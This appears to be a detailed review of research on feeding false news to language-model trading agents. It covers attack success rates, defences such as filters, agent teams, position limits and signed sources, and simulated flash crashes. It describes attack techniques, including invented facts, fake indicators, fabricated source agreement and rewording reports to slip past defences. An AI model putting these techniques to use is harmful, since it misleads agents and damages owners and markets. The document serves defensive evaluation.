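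Wang and Saxena changed both the label and the item's position, so either could explain the difference. Testing all four combinations (marked or unmarked, at the start or at the end) would easily separate the two effects. If a product sorts news by time or relevance, the tester should also place false items where the product would put them.

Blended presentation is the right default for testing fake news because it measures how the agent treats an item it has no warning about. A separate condition with marked items is still useful for showing whether the agent can disregard an item it has been warned about. An owner would want to know this before adding a detector that labels suspicious news.

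Wang and Saxena consider the main 62% figure a conservative estimate for GPT-4o-mini because it comes from items with a warning label. That is plausible, but they tested only event texts without the label, not prompt injections. The label might weaken commands even more than it weakens false reports, so the gap between 62% and 14% could be smaller in an ordinary news feed.

Because the 12 texts had already succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, the table doesn't show how the other models would respond to a typical text from the full set.

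### Larger models from the same company

Wang and Saxena also tried five of their strongest texts on two larger OpenAI models, using marked items on five stocks.

| Model | Invented facts | Change of mood | Fake indicators | Apparent agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

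The average counts invented facts twice because two of the five texts used them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have nearly the same average, but GPT-4o almost always acted on invented facts and never on the fake indicators, while GPT-5 acted on the fake indicators more often than on invented facts.

Wang and Saxena infer that GPT-4o compared the fake indicators with the real ones in its prompt but had nothing to compare an invented arrest with. This may be right, but they tested each of the last three techniques with only one text on five stocks. If GPT-4o would have bought some of those stocks anyway, bullish indicators could not have changed its decision. To rule this out, the paper would need to report each model's decisions without the false news.

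GPT-5 never acted on the invented facts for the two stocks it had planned to hold. Wang and Saxena read this as limited resistance to an unverified report. But it could also be because the agent owned no shares in those companies, so holding was sensible even if the report was true. On the other three stocks, the same two texts changed about 72% of decisions, according to the paper's overall rate. GPT-5 probably followed the rules about positions better than GPT-4o-mini did, which is useful but doesn't show that it doubted the news.

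Wang and Saxena report the null control described in the section on scoring only for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the changes in GPT-5's decisions could therefore be random, particularly because users can't lower its temperature.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Wang and Saxena chose inexpensive models, arguing that traders need quick decisions, that costs add up over many stocks, and that existing trading software uses such models.

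Their argument about speed doesn't fit their own agent well. In the day-by-day simulation, the agent decides after the market closes and trades at the next opening price, so a slower model would have all night to run. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The current model costs about $0.0005 per decision, so one 100 times as expensive would cost about five cents per stock per day. Some owners will still choose the cheapest model, but there is little reason to assume all will.

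The models in Wang and Saxena's review are more recent, and they also received four real hoaxes, each with its original type of source. These were a 2000 press release that briefly wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the American technology company Emulex, the 2013 Associated Press post, a 2022 post from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly, and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon.

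| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press post (without Obama's name) | about 2% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | about 2% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly post | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The figures are the percentage of decisions that were to sell, except for Luna's two 2% figures, which are its combined percentage of decisions other than hold on those two hoaxes.

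Luna usually held its shares after the reports of explosions, and it nearly always replied that the news needed confirmation. But it always sold after the Emulex press release and usually sold after the unsourced report of an investigation. Its caution therefore depended on the story, perhaps because it treated an explosion as something other outlets would quickly confirm, or as less relevant to the company's shares. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

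Using old hoaxes carries another risk, because a model may recognise a famous hoax without being able to detect a new one. When the Associated Press post included Obama's name, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of cases. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. After Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Testers should therefore write new stories or change the details that identify old ones.

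Zhang and Stadie provide the broadest evidence on recent models, though their systems make forecasts and don't trade. They wrote a false article for each of 183 stock questions and placed it first among five news passages. Each article reported an event without giving a price or a forecast, so the model had to infer which way the price would move. Before the test, they asked the models about 20 dated events from the period, and no model knew any of them.

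The main measure, reversal, is the share of forecasts that moved to the attacker's side when the clean forecast had been on the other side.

| Model | Stock forecasts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% |

These rates leave out forecasts that already agreed with the attacker, so they aren't comparable with Wang and Saxena's 62%. They also include some random variation, since about 17% of opposing forecasts reversed when Zhang and Stadie repeated the clean run. The false articles had a much larger effect than this on every model.

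Zhang and Stadie also ran a control that *Fake News, Real Crashes* lacks, in which they replaced the false article with a genuine one. They counted a decision as changed when the model switched between predicting a rise, predicting a fall and making no call. The genuine articles changed 22% of decisions, while the false ones, which were written for the question, changed 64%. The genuine articles did not necessarily report major events, so this comparison doesn't show that the models trust false news more than equally important true news.

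Both studies found that a single false report changes most of the decisions it could change, and neither found a model that reliably resisted one. This agreement is useful because their methods differ so much. Wang and Saxena used short texts and an agent that buys and sells, while Zhang and Stadie used full articles, four two-week periods and newer models.

Zhang and Stadie also measured how often a false article reaches the model when the system does its own searching, a step missing from Wang and Saxena's trials. Four simple search methods found the article in only 2–4% of runs, and a method that searched by both keywords and meaning found it in 15%. Rebuilt versions of two leading forecasting systems, which use differently worded searches from several agents or separate runs, found it in about 90%.

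Reading more news also made each false article less influential in most cases. With models other than Grok, the two larger systems reversed 54% and 60% of opposing forecasts after seeing the false article, compared with 80% for the simpler systems. With Grok 4.20, the larger systems reversed 96% and 93%. A trading agent that reads a few headlines may therefore miss a false report that a more thorough agent finds, but whether the thorough agent resists it depends heavily on its model.

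## Testing defences without blinding the agent to real news

A defence can stop more attacks simply by blocking more news. Testers therefore also measure the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of genuine news or clean runs that a defence wrongly blocks. The fair score for a defence is the attack success rate (ASR) against it at a fixed FPR.

### Scoring a defence

A filter is useful only if it does better than random blocking at the same FPR. Discarding half of all items at random would cut the 62% success rate in Wang and Saxena's main test to about 31%, but the FPR would be 50%. At an FPR of 5%, random blocking would leave the success rate at about 59%.

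Most defences also have a threshold, such as the level of trust an item needs before the agent may read it. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more genuine news, so a developer can make almost any defence look strong by setting a strict threshold. Wang and Saxena therefore want testers to report the remaining ASR across the whole range of thresholds rather than a single pair of figures.

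When false news is rare, most of the items a filter blocks can be genuine, even if its false positive rate (FPR) is low. Suppose one item in 1,000 is false, and a filter blocks 90% of false items and 5% of genuine ones. Of every 1,000 items, it blocks about 51, of which about 50 are genuine and fewer than 2% are false. For half of the blocked items to be false, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%.

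The same filter looks much better in a test with many false items. If one item in ten is false, as in Na and colleagues' default setting, two thirds of the alarms are correct. A tester should therefore report the catch rate and the false positive rate separately, so that an owner can estimate how many alarms to expect from an ordinary news feed.

It also matters which genuine news the filter blocks. Suppose 2% of genuine items report major events, and a filter blocks all of these and 3% of the rest. Its overall FPR is only about 5%, yet the agent never sees news of a major event. A filter that reacts to urgent wording could easily behave this way.

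Wang and Saxena's proposed test procedure measures the FPR on repeats of the clean run, which contain ordinary news and no major events. A filter that blocked every report of an arrest could still score an FPR of zero, because the clean runs contain no such reports. The procedure also needs a set of genuine reports of major events, like the positive control described in the section on scoring.

A tester should specify whether the false-positive rate counts items or decisions. If an agent reads 20 genuine items a day and a filter has an independent 5% chance of blocking each one, it blocks at least one on 64% of days. Most of those items would not have affected a trade. It is more useful for an owner to know how often the defence prevents a trade that the agent would have made on genuine news.

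### What a filter can learn from the text alone

The simplest defence is a filter that checks each news item and flags those that look false. Wang and Saxena argue that such a filter cannot work well against information injection. Their argument applies to a filter that checks one item at a time without access to other sources or the agent's market data.

A false report of an arrest can match a true one word for word, so a filter that classifies identical texts the same way must block both or neither. If the texts are similar but not identical, the filter can catch more false reports only by using features that are more common in false reports than in genuine news.

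Wang and Saxena's evidence that the features overlap comes from their small test of credibility cues, such as a named source or urgent wording. The argument about identical reports doesn't depend on this test.

The argument leaves out how often each kind of report is true. Suppose nine in ten unsourced posts about an arrest are false, but only one in 10,000 earnings reports is. A filter that blocks all unsourced posts about arrests would be right 90% of the time. It would also block the one genuine post in ten, but an owner might accept that loss. A text-only filter can therefore work against kinds of claims that are usually false, but an attacker can respond by choosing a kind that is usually true, such as an earnings report.

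Jiang and colleagues' *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* partly tests the premises by measuring how well models detect financial misinformation without reference facts. The best of the 14 models tested on single paragraphs was right 53.6% of the time without worked examples. If half the paragraphs were manipulated, this model's catch rate was only about seven percentage points higher than its FPR. If the same gap held at an FPR of 5%, the filter would catch 12% of false items. Wang and Saxena's 62% would then fall to about 54%, assuming that the filter caught strong and weak attacks equally often.

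The 14 models' failure supports the premise that false and genuine financial news look alike to a general language model, but a specialised text-only detector might still do better. Jiang and colleagues also altered real news, which may leave inconsistencies that a careful reader could find. Wang and Saxena invented whole events, and a short invented report may contain no such inconsistencies.

The same models did far better when they could compare the altered version with the original. That task was easier because they already knew something had changed, but the result still suggests that a defence should look for the original article instead of judging the text in isolation. This helps against AutoRedTrader's altered news, which always has an original, but not against a report of an invented arrest, which has none.

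### Checking news against past prices

Liu and colleagues tested a defence that gives AutoRedTrader's Bitcoin agent a short summary of past market data before it makes a decision. The summary is meant to help the agent notice when news doesn't fit recent market behaviour. It doesn't label news as true or false.

The program calculates six indicators from adjusted closing prices:

| Indicator | What it measures |
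|---|---|
| Price | The adjusted closing price |
| Return | The change from one day to the next |
| Volatility | How much daily returns varied over five days |
| Drawdown | The largest fall from a peak over 20 days |
| Trend divergence | The gap between the short-term and long-term trends |
| Anomaly | How far the price departs from its usual pattern, after removing the trend and repeating cycles |

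The program puts the indicators on a common scale and groups them into windows of fixed length, for example 30 trading days. The latest window describes the current market. The program then searches for similar past windows and summarises how the price moved after each one, using only data from before the decision.

With this summary, the attack changed 11 of 60 decisions (18.33%) instead of 16 (26.67%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence makes the agent more robust, but the difference of five decisions is one short of the minimum for statistical significance given in the section on scoring.

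The search for similar windows may also have had few distinct windows to choose from. Liu and colleagues state that they used two months of Bitcoin data as evidence, which is only enough for two 30-day windows that don't overlap. If the program had no other history, most of the "similar" windows overlapped with the current one, and the agent saw nearly the same prices again.

#### Why the agent read fewer false items

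The misinformation exposure rate (MER), the share of retrieved items that were manipulated, also fell, from 69% to 41.66%. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues add the summary before the agent chooses an action and don't mention any change to the news search. They suggest that market evidence helps the agent filter or resist misleading news, but they don't explain how it would affect retrieval.

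There are several possible explanations:

- The price summary may become part of the agent's search query, so that the search finds different news.
- The program may count price records as retrieved items. If the agent retrieved two price records for every three news items, the MER would fall from 69% to about 41% even if the news was exactly the same.
- Different trades leave different memories and reflections, which could affect later searches.
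- AutoRedTrader learns from changed decisions, so it may have generated different false news against the defended agent.

Lower exposure alone could account for the result. If the number of changed decisions were proportional to exposure, we would expect about ten changes when exposure fell to 41.66%, and the defended agent made 11. There would then be no sign that the agent judged the false items any better. This is only a rough check, because higher exposure doesn't always change more decisions. The LIFE attack had the highest MER but the fewest changed decisions.

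A direct test would give the agent the same retrieved items with and without the price summary. Any difference in its decisions would then come from how it used the news. A second test could let the search run normally and measure whether the summary also changes what the agent finds.

#### When genuine news should contradict past prices

Liu and colleagues report no clean run with the price summary, so it isn't clear how the defence affects decisions on genuine news. It's also unclear which clean run they used as the baseline for the 11 changed decisions. If they used the original one, the summary itself may have caused some of the changes, which would make the defence look weaker than it is. If they used a separate clean run with the summary, an agent that reacted less to all news would look robust.

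An agent can disprove some claims by checking them against past prices. If a report states that Bitcoin fell 30% last week but price records show a rise, the report is wrong. The same check should work against AutoRedTrader's altered figures whenever the agent has the real ones.

Past prices can't show whether something new has happened. A takeover offer may follow months of decline, and a fraud charge may follow a rally. Such news is valuable because earlier prices didn't reflect it. An agent that trusts news less when it contradicts the trend will be slow to react at turning points, such as Bitcoin's recovery after its fall on 10 March 2023. It may also put more trust in false news that fits the trend.

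To measure how much a defence blinds the agent to real news, a tester would need four groups of news: true reports that fit the trend, true reports that contradict it, and false reports of each kind. If the defence reduces the agent's reaction equally to true and false reports that contradict the trend, it has only made the agent rely less on news. A useful defence would reduce the reaction to false reports more than the reaction to true ones.

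### Teams of agents

Another possible defence is to divide the decision among several language-model agents. Wang and Saxena compared their single agent with three kinds of team:

- In the **chain**, a news analyst passes its report to a risk evaluator, which passes its own to a trader.
- In the **aggregator team** (called a star in the paper), three analysts cover fundamentals, technical indicators and market mood. An aggregator combines their reports for a trader.
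- In the **debate**, three analysts form their own views and exchange them over two rounds. A trader then reads the full record.

The final trader followed the same rules in every case, and each team received the same market data and news. The test used one false text for each of the five techniques, on eight stocks, with five repeats. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| False information | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
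|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invented fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Change of mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Apparent agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |
| Average against the team's own clean decisions | 75% | 31% | 10% | 84% |

The last row is the fairer comparison, for the reasons given in the section on scoring. There, the debate appears to do worse than having no team at all, although the test is too small to be sure. The debate also needs more model calls than the aggregator team, so adding agents and discussion doesn't help by itself.

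Wang and Saxena suggest that the aggregator gives the trader a cautious summary because it checks the false claim against the other analysts' reports and the real indicators. In the debate, the analysts' exchange makes the claim look like a consensus. The false story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run of all three teams, so the successful teams didn't remove it. Their traders read about it and decided not to act.

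A simpler explanation for part of the effect could be that the trader in an aggregator team reads a summary of the news, which may leave out the urgent wording and named sources that made the original convincing. The trader in a debate reads the full record, which is more likely to include these details. A tester could check this by giving the single agent a neutral summary of the news. If its ASR also fell sharply, an owner could get much of the benefit with one extra model call.

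#### The cost to genuine news

Wang and Saxena give the aggregator team a false positive rate of about 0%, because its clean decisions matched the single agent's on all eight stocks. With only eight decisions, the true rate could be as high as about 31%.

More importantly, none of these decisions involved genuine major news. The aggregator team's analysts all read the same news feed, so they cannot confirm a report independently. If the team ignores an invented fact 88% of the time, it can be expected to ignore a true report with the same wording and market data just as often.

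In practice, market data might lead the team to react to true reports more often than to false ones. After a true report, the price will often have fallen by the time a daily agent makes its decision, and the technical analyst can see the fall. To test this, a tester would have to give the team genuine major reports along with the prices from those days.

The paper counts a new text-only filter as a material improvement on the aggregator team if it halves the ASR at an FPR of 5% or less. This makes sense only if the filter halves the aggregator team's own ASR of 9.5%. Halving the undefended agent's 62% would leave an ASR of 31%, which is worse than the aggregator team's, and the reported FPR would be no better.

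### Other tests of agent teams

Two other studies tested team structures, with different attacks and scores. In Na and colleagues' experiments, three analysts covered market data, social media and news. They made the final decision by majority vote, by revising their reports after reading one another's, in a chain, or through a single decision-maker. The table shows how often planted news produced the attacker's target trade on days when the team would have done something else without it.

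| Model and target | Majority vote | Peer revision | Chain | Single decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

Voting was the most resistant structure in three of the four rows and the least resistant in the other. With GPT-4.1, the voting team held on 96% of days in the clean run because its analysts rarely agreed on a trade. Sales were especially rare, and a misled analyst's vote to sell was almost never joined by a second. But on 44.6% of the days that counted in the buying test, at least one of the other analysts was already voting to buy, so one misled analyst was enough to create a majority. That share is close to the 44.2% success rate.

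When the attack reached two of the three analysts, the success rate for planted news rose to 68.7%. A vote therefore protects the team only while most analysts use sources the attacker can't reach and don't already favour the attacker's trade.

Na and colleagues also proposed a score to predict how much of a false report survives. They assumed that each extra step of combining reports weakens the false one and that a vote removes it. The score fits the average results for the four structures fairly well, but its correlation with ASR across all 240 combinations of model, attack, asset and structure was only 0.18. One reason is that the peer-revision team, with Qwen and a selling attack, was more vulnerable than the team with a single decision-maker, perhaps because analysts repeated the false report when they revised their own.

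The team with a single decision-maker is the most similar to Wang and Saxena's aggregator team, but it wasn't the most resistant in any row. The studies used different models, instructions and definitions of success, and Wang and Saxena's team had a separate trader after the aggregator. Their 9% result therefore doesn't show that other teams with an aggregator would be as resistant.

Both studies did find that the right team can be harder to fool than one agent. When Na and colleagues combined three kinds of buying attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 70.2% against a single GPT-4.1 agent and 29.1–48.1% against the teams. With Qwen, it was 87.9% against the single agent and 60.1–82.2% against the teams. One of the three attacks changed an agent's instructions, so these rates don't measure the effect of false news alone.

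Using a team of agents also creates new places to attack. When Na and colleagues rewrote the prompt of one researcher agent so that it argued for the attacker's trade in the team's debate, the attack succeeded on 41.9% of eligible days when the goal was a sale and 53.3% when it was a purchase. This attack requires access to the team's prompts, but it shows that one agent's arguments can mislead the others.

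#### Probably one project, not two

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is probably an earlier version of the project by Na and colleagues, so it probably doesn't provide independent support for these results. Its abstract lists the same four roles (analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager) and the same five attacks, though neither text confirms that the papers come from the same project.

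The conference study used six technology stocks and also combined attacks, while Na and colleagues used four stocks and Bitcoin and compared team structures. The conference abstract gives no success rates. Until the connection between the two studies is clear, they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

#### Measuring beliefs instead of trades

Sua and colleagues measured how much false posts changed the forecasts of a team of agents trading Apple shares in a replay of November 2021. An attacker added strongly negative posts until they made up 15–75% of the posts the social media analyst read. The news and fundamentals analysts received no false material. The study averaged each result over five runs.

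The table shows the change in the final forecast score, where a more negative number means a stronger shift towards pessimism. Each range covers the five levels of false posts.

| Structure | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −1.46 to −1.90 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.55 to −0.87 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.63 to −0.94 |
| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.29 to −0.41 |
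| Three coordinators with different pairs of sources | −0.31 to −0.41 | −0.25 to −0.34 |

Separating the analysts from the coordinator brought the largest improvement. The more elaborate designs helped less consistently. With GPT-4o-mini, the optimistic and pessimistic pair hardly improved on a single coordinator, and with Qwen, two ordinary coordinators did slightly worse than one.

The three-coordinator design suggests why some teams resist attacks. One coordinator combined fundamentals with social media, another social media with news, and the third news with fundamentals. One of them shifted its forecast by no more than −0.04 in any test, while the other two shifted much more. The stable one was probably the coordinator that used news and fundamentals, since the false posts never reached its sources. If so, giving the coordinators separate sources mattered more than having three opinions.

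Sua and colleagues didn't test how the teams react to true bad news. A coordinator that always considers optimistic views may also underreact when a company is in trouble. They note that the results could differ in a long market decline, where persistently negative posts may match the facts.

### Position limits, corroboration and signed sources

The defences so far try to stop false news from changing the agent's decision. An owner can also limit how much a single unverified report may change the account, require confirmation from another source, accept certain claims only from a signed source, or have the agent make smaller trades when it has little confidence in the source. Wang and Saxena recommend all four of these measures and the aggregator team, but they tested only the aggregator team.

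The paper's software for testing defences includes an example defence that combines several of these ideas. A text filter first flags commands and very urgent wording. A second stage gives each item a trust score based on the agent's indicators, a table of company names and agreement between sources. The last stage limits trade size according to that score. The paper gives no attack success rate or false positive rate for this example.

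#### Position limits

A position limit can restrict trading on false news without identifying the news as false. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of a stock and may sell no more than 10% of it in response to one unverified report. A false report of an arrest can then trigger a sale of at most $1,000.

The limit also applies to true reports. If the arrest is real and the stock falls 20% before the agent can confirm it, the agent avoids only $200 of a $2,000 loss. The benefit depends on how quickly the agent can verify a report and lift the limit. The limit should apply to all unverified reports in a given period combined, or an attacker could publish ten of them and make the agent sell nearly everything.

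Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure of a position limit because a small sale counts as a changed decision just as a large one does. Nearly all the successful attacks in Wang and Saxena's main test changed the action, not just the number of shares, so a position limit might leave the ASR almost unchanged while making each success far less harmful. A tester should measure the largest change in position that false news can cause and compare it with the change the limit allows after genuine news.

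#### Independent corroboration

Requiring a second source works only if the sources are independent. Ten websites that copy one press release amount to one source. A program that only counted the sources mentioned in an article would also accept Wang and Saxena's texts with made-up agreement between sources, so the defence has to trace each report back to its origin.

The team experiments provide indirect evidence for holding back a trade until a second outlet confirms the news, though neither study tested such a rule. Sua and colleagues' results suggest that a coordinator with untouched sources can stay almost unaffected, and Na and colleagues' vote became much weaker when the attack reached a second analyst.

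A test of such a rule should measure the delay as well as the false positive rate. A true report that the rule accepts after two hours doesn't count as a false positive, but the agent may have missed most of the price move by then. The tester therefore needs the time each outlet published the news, which a dataset with only calendar dates doesn't provide.

#### Signed sources

A digital signature lets a program check who issued a text and whether anyone has changed it since. An agent could accept an earnings report only if it matches a signed company statement or an official filing. This should work well against false reports of earnings, buybacks and dividends, because a company would normally publish the real news itself. False reports of strong earnings and of buybacks were among the more effective attacks in Wang and Saxena's tests.

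A valid signature shows who published a post, but not whether the post is true. Checking signatures would expose the false Eli Lilly post, which came from an impersonator, but it might not have stopped the 2013 Associated Press hoax, because the attackers controlled the agency's real account. Whether they could have signed the post would depend on where the agency kept its signing key.

Many true reports would have no signature from the company they concern. A company is unlikely to be the first to announce its chief executive's arrest, and a short-seller's report comes from an outsider. An agent that ignored all unsigned claims would miss this news or receive it late. Wang and Saxena also point out that the infrastructure for signed news doesn't exist yet. Na and colleagues likewise suggest checking where news comes from and how reliable the source is, but they didn't test this.

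### A fresh attack for each defence

Replaying old attacks against a new defence can show only that it stops those attacks. A real attacker would change the manipulated news once the old version stopped working. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2026 paper that Wang and Saxena cite, reports that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Tests of larger models and of prompts hardened with successful attacks therefore need to include adaptive attacks too.

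Attackers can adapt to each defence. They can reword news until it passes a text filter, choose a false story that fits the recent price trend, place reports in two sources to defeat a corroboration rule, or spread the attack over many reports to get around a position limit. Tests that leave out these adaptations will usually make the defence look stronger than it is.

The most effective attack can also change with the agent's structure. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the fake indicators changed 88% of the single agent's decisions but only 3% of the aggregator team's. One-sided evidence was much less effective than the fake indicators against the single agent, but it was the most effective attack against the team. A tester who used only the strongest attack on the single agent would have missed the team's main weakness.

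Wang and Saxena wrote one attack for the debate team, adding a claim that analysts had unanimously agreed to sell, which they expected to influence the debate. It raised the debate's ASR from 97% to 100%, but it also raised the single agent's from 83% to 100%. The debate's ASR was already so high that the test could show little increase. They did not report an attack designed for the aggregator team, so its 9% ASR was measured only against fixed texts.

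AutoRedTrader's attack may have adapted somewhat to the price summary during the test, because the program learns from changes in the agent's decisions. But it has no step for choosing false news that agrees with past prices, which would be the natural way to get around this defence.

A defence can weaken an attack even when the attacker adapts to get past it. If a filter blocks urgent wording, for example, the attacker may have to use calmer, less convincing wording. The tester should therefore measure how often the new texts pass the filter and how often those that pass change a trade. Multiplying the two rates gives the success rate per attempt.

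In a fair test, the tester would set the defence's threshold on one set of genuine news and then freeze it. The attack program would learn in one period and be scored in another, as in a test without a defence. The tester would then measure the false-positive rate on genuine major reports not used to set the threshold. Even if the defence blocked none of these reports, the tester would need about 60 independent ones to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

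## From changed decisions to losses and market effects

A changed decision, a loss to the agent's owner and a movement of the market are three different outcomes, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, a false report might make an agent sell 50 shares of a large company that it would otherwise have kept. The sale is far too small to move the price, and it leaves the owner worse off if the price later rises and better off if it falls.

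Attack success rates measure only whether an attack changed the agent's decisions. Changed decisions don't reliably lead to losses, since most of the attacks on AutoRedTrader's Bitcoin agent raised its return.

### A two-month backtest

Wang and Saxena measured the effect in dollars for their GPT-4o-mini agent. They ran it day by day through two months of recorded prices for six stocks, three times each. The account held $10,000 in equity and could borrow another $10,000 on margin. One attack used several invented sources that seemed to agree on good news, and the other used a false report of the chief executive's arrest.

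A single false news item had little effect. Compared with the clean run, the account ended $30 higher on average after good news and $125 higher after bad news, but ordinary price movements could explain these differences.

Repeating the false news throughout the period had a larger effect. The table shows how the account's final value and maximum drawdown differed from those in the clean run.

| Stock | Good news: value | Good news: drawdown | Bad news: value | Bad news: drawdown |
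|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
| Average | +$1,309 | +7.9 | −$309 | −4.1 |

False good news left owners $1,309 better off on average, but Micron accounts for 62% of the total gain. The median gain is $746, and the average without Micron is $590.

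The gain came mainly from the particular stocks Wang and Saxena chose. The attack made the agent buy shares, and most of those shares happened to go up. The same attack lost money on Apple. Wang and Saxena attribute the gain to a rising market, but the S&P 500 rose only 0.6% in those two months, which would have earned about $96 on a $16,000 position.

False bad news made the agent sell or stay out of the market. If it stayed in cash the whole time, its shortfall on each stock equals the clean agent's profit on that stock. This would explain why the attack reduced returns on Alphabet, Micron and Devon, where the clean agent did well, but improved them on Meta, where the clean agent lost money.

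Six stocks are too few to establish either average. If we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for good news runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,300, and the interval for bad news runs from a loss of about $830 to a gain of about $220. The two attacks also used different techniques, so the table can't show whether good or bad news has the larger effect.

The good-news attack caused deeper drawdowns that the final values don't show. The Microsoft account ended $503 ahead, but its worst fall was 16.7 points deeper than in the clean run. An owner who sold at the low point would have missed the recovery, and a broker can force a sale when an account with borrowed money falls too far.

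### From one agent to 10,000

Each false good-news item led the agent to place orders worth $16,000–17,000, or roughly 80% of the $20,000 it could spend. If 10,000 identical agents each bought $16,000 of the same stock, they would buy $160 million of it. This is arithmetic rather than a measurement, and it depends on several assumptions:

- All the agents receive the false item. Whether they do depends heavily on how they search for news, as Zhang and Stadie found.
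- They trade at the same moment. Agents that decide after the close and buy at the next opening would do so, but others run on their own schedules.
- They react in the same way, despite different models, instructions and holdings.
- No person stops the order. Robinhood's built-in agents ask for approval by default.

To reach that total, every agent must also follow the stock and have its cash available. An agent that has already bought $16,000 of shares can spend only about $4,000 more, so we can't multiply the total by the number of days in a campaign. After bad news, agents that can't sell short can sell only the shares they own.

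The total is much smaller under weaker assumptions. If half the agents receive the item, 62% of those change their decision to a purchase, and 20% of those trade without approval, the orders come to about $10 million. The 62% is the average success rate from Wang and Saxena's main test, and the other two rates are invented for illustration.

The value of the agents' orders, even at $160 million, does not measure the owners' losses or the attacker's profit. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded ahead of the agents might earn about $10 per agent, or $100,000 from 10,000 agents. That person would need capital and broker access.

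The $10 comes from a formula for price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price. The unit of the impact figure is unclear, but the result fits a thinly traded stock that moves by about 0.16% when someone buys $16,000 of it. At that rate, buying $160 million would raise the price by 1,600%. The formula may be reasonable for one small order, but it can't be scaled up to 10,000 agents.

### What a simulated exchange adds

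In a historical replay, where orders don't move prices, a tester can add up the agents' orders but can't find out what the next buyer would pay or whether a rising price would attract more buyers.

A simulated exchange can show how changed decisions lead to losses and market effects if its prices respond to orders realistically. The tester needs a matching run without false news, as many waiting orders as a real stock would have, traders who take the other side of the agents' trades, and realistic schedules for the agents.

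The effect on prices can depend on liquidity, the supply of waiting orders. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) describes a market of 15 language-model agents with so many background orders that prices could barely move. According to the paper, small price changes in such a market don't measure price impact. A simulated market's liquidity should also shrink under stress. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), the same net selling moves the price further as the market's ability to recover weakens.

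In their review of agent designs, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to see how many agents it takes to cause a crash. A share is always worth $100. Each second, the price moves in proportion to net buying or selling, plus a little random noise. When the market is volatile, the price moves up to five times as far per share traded. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. It buys or sells with the probabilities Wang and Saxena had measured for real models.

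Most of the agents received a false report of a regulatory investigation ten minutes into a simulated hour of trading. With agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% of runs with 150, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more.

Speed mattered more than the amount sold. The 200 agents together owned about $6 million of shares. In the same market, a program that sold $12 million over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more because each sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes. When the agents' decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

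The owners also lost money in a way that would not show up in a replay. With 400 agents, the owners ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares, because the agents sold during a fall that they were causing. The price then recovered within minutes.

A simulated version of the trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never triggered in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause depends on how far the price moves from its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too. A simple rule that froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for a language model, reduced the largest price fall per run, on average, from about 9.6% to 1.1% with 400 agents.

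These agent counts apply to a thinly traded stock. When Wang and Saxena made the market ten times deeper, a crash took roughly ten times as many agents. The simulation is good evidence that similar agents can turn one false report into a crash, but we can't use it to estimate how many it would take for a particular stock on a real exchange.

### The tariff report of April 2025

False news can also move real prices without trading agents being involved. In April 2025, a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett gave a noncommittal answer, but posts on X turned it into a report that the president was considering a pause.

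Market Realist's *AI-generated fake news has the power to trigger a stock market crash* (2026) retells the events from CNN's analysis. The first post appeared at 10:11 a.m., and share prices surged within minutes. CNBC showed the claim in a banner, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. Prices fell back after the White House denied the report.

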